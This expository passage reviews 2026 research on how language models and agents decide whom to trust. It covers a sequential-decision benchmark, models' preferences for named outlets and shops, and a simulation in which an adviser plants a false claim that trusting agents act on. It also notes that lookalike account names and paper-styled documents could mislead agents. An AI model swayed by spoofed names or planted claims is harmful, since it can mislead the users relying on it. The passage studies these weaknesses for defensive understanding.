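An agent can judge a source's reliability correctly and still fail to act on that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that a benchmark called Learn2Discern tests language models separately for misjudging reliability and for failing to act on a correct judgment. The paper also cites research in which models adjusted their trust to other agents' track records.

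Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, focus on the decisions models make. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with partners that sometimes fail, such as advisers who recommend shipping routes. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check the partner's work, help the partner improve or do the job itself. The instructions give the cost of each action and the probabilities that govern the partner's performance.

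Because the rules are explicit, a computer can find the best decision at every point by working backward from the end:

total cost of an action = expected cost now + Σ P(feedback) × lowest total cost after that feedback

The last term adds value to an action for what it teaches the agent about its partner. In 15 of the scenarios, the best opening choice is slightly worse at first but reveals information that improves later decisions. The table shows how seven models did.

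| Model | Decisions correct | All three decisions correct | Chose to learn when it paid (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

In one of the 15 scenarios, a model can reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both has an expected cost of 1.84 in the first round, against 1.86 for relying on one. But a model that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, not which adviser was right. Over all three rounds, reserving both costs 9.28 and relying on one costs 8.68. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both. A bad adviser would benefit from this kind of caution, because an agent that sees only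 the combined result can't tell which adviser was bad.

Models did react to evidence. Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of cases that differed only in the partner's history or in how its results came about. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their decision in every pair where they should have, and in none of the others. But Sonnet made the best decision in both cases in only 86% of pairs. For example, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini instead chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guarantee after a failure.

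The models also paid for checks they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip testing, Sonnet bought a test 29 times and Gemini 26 times. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. In seven scenarios where useful information came from the ordinary work, Sonnet passed it up every time, but it always bought the audit in seven matching scenarios that offered the information that way. Its trouble with learning was therefore not a general reluctance to check.

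Better estimates of reliability didn't solve the problem. In 24 scenarios, the researchers gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect Bayesian would calculate. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and Luna corrected four of its six but made three new ones.

Most of these partners are unreliable rather than hostile, and the models know the rules that govern them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score therefore shows that a model can use evidence very well when it knows how its sources produce it. A manipulative source would try to hide how it produces its evidence.

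### Trusting a name

When an agent has no record of a source, it may rely on the source's name or description. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, showed four language models other respondents' answers to questions about reading, reasoning and morality. The models followed answers attributed to human experts more than similar answers attributed to friends or other language models, even when the experts' answers were wrong.

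*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured language models' preferences for particular publishers, journals and shops. The researchers gave twelve models pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source names, and asked which was better. Larger models in particular had strong preferences, and tended to agree with one another. Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose papers labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision.

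Khan and colleagues then used real news coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When they swapped the outlet names on the articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favor any outlet made little difference.

Models were less consistent about credentials. Some preferred outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date.

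In these tests the researchers supplied the texts, but Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied twelve models that searched the web themselves for products, hotels and research papers. Sources differ in what they offer, so they compared items that met the same requirements. They also rotated the search results so that each item appeared once in every position. Every model favored some sources and avoided others. All twelve favored Walmart, for example, choosing its items 11 to 25 percentage points more often than those of an average shopping site.

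Song and colleagues then compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. The table shows the median across models and types of search for cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent chose the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

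A preference for a name can be reasonable, since a well-known shop may have better delivery or service that the search results don't mention. Two further tests suggest that the names themselves also had an effect. Hiding the source names and addresses weakened the preferences, and putting a preferred source's name on the same item made agents choose it more often.

Missing information seems to explain part of the effect, because the preferences weakened when the researchers filled in details that the search results had left out. The preferences also weakened when they prompted the agent to counter its preconceptions about sources, a more specific instruction than Khan and colleagues' request not to be biased.

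Training can also create such preferences. When Song and colleagues trained models on examples in which one source usually had the better item, the models learned to favor that source. Training on examples in which each source had the better item equally often could weaken an existing preference. A source that became favored through training might stay favored after its quality declined, at least until someone retrained the model.

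Names are also easy to imitate. Khan and colleagues found that models usually treat a source's web address or social media account much like the source itself if it resembles the source's name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other outlets 80% of the time by name, but only 53% of the time by its real account name, @apfactcheck. A fake account with a more familiar-looking name might be preferred more often than the real one. The researchers warn of this risk but didn't test fake accounts. A document's format can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues found that research agents accepted false claims more often from documents styled as research papers.

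### One falsehood, three levels of trust

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) changed an agent's trust and then measured the damage from a lie, which none of the experiments above did. They used a simulated mining settlement where five software agents draw water, mine ore and haul it. The agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models. A central ledger checks each action they attempt against the actual state of the settlement and blocks anything impossible.

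An outside adviser told every agent about a load of ore that didn't exist. The researchers had set by hand how much the agents trusted this adviser. Trusting agents accepted its claims, and distrusting agents rejected them. In a third group, the claim entered the agents' beliefs without a trust check. Each group had three runs of one simulated week each.

| Trust in the adviser | What the agents did with the claim | Futile actions in each run |
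|---|---|---|
| Trusting (+0.6) | Believed it | 961, 837, 877 |
| No trust check | Believed it | 884, 992, 897 |
| Distrusting (−0.5) | Rejected it | 0, 0, 0 |

The claim was identical in every run and reached the agents at the same simulated minute, so the difference in trust caused the difference in wasted effort. The ledger rejected all 5,455 impossible actions, and the researchers traced all but seven of them fully to the false claim. The ledger kept that claim out of the settlement's official record, but it couldn't stop the agents from wasting time acting on it.

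The size of the loss is due more to how these agents act than to trust. They act on any belief, however weakly held, and don't learn from refusals, so they kept trying to move the same nonexistent ore all week. In another experiment, agents wasted about 830 actions on a false belief they had invented themselves. An agent that gave up after a few refusals would have lost much less. In a separate test without this lie, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran the settlement and tried to use a reserved resource one to three times per run, while the rule-based agents tried about 40 times.

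Agents in this experiment also accept a claim at any positive level of trust, so the results don't show whether moderate trust would have done less harm than strong trust. They also don't show how much distrust harms an agent when the adviser is honest. Marsden and colleagues did run trusting and distrusting agents with a language model adviser and no planted lie, but in 266 consultations the adviser never made a claim for them to accept or reject.
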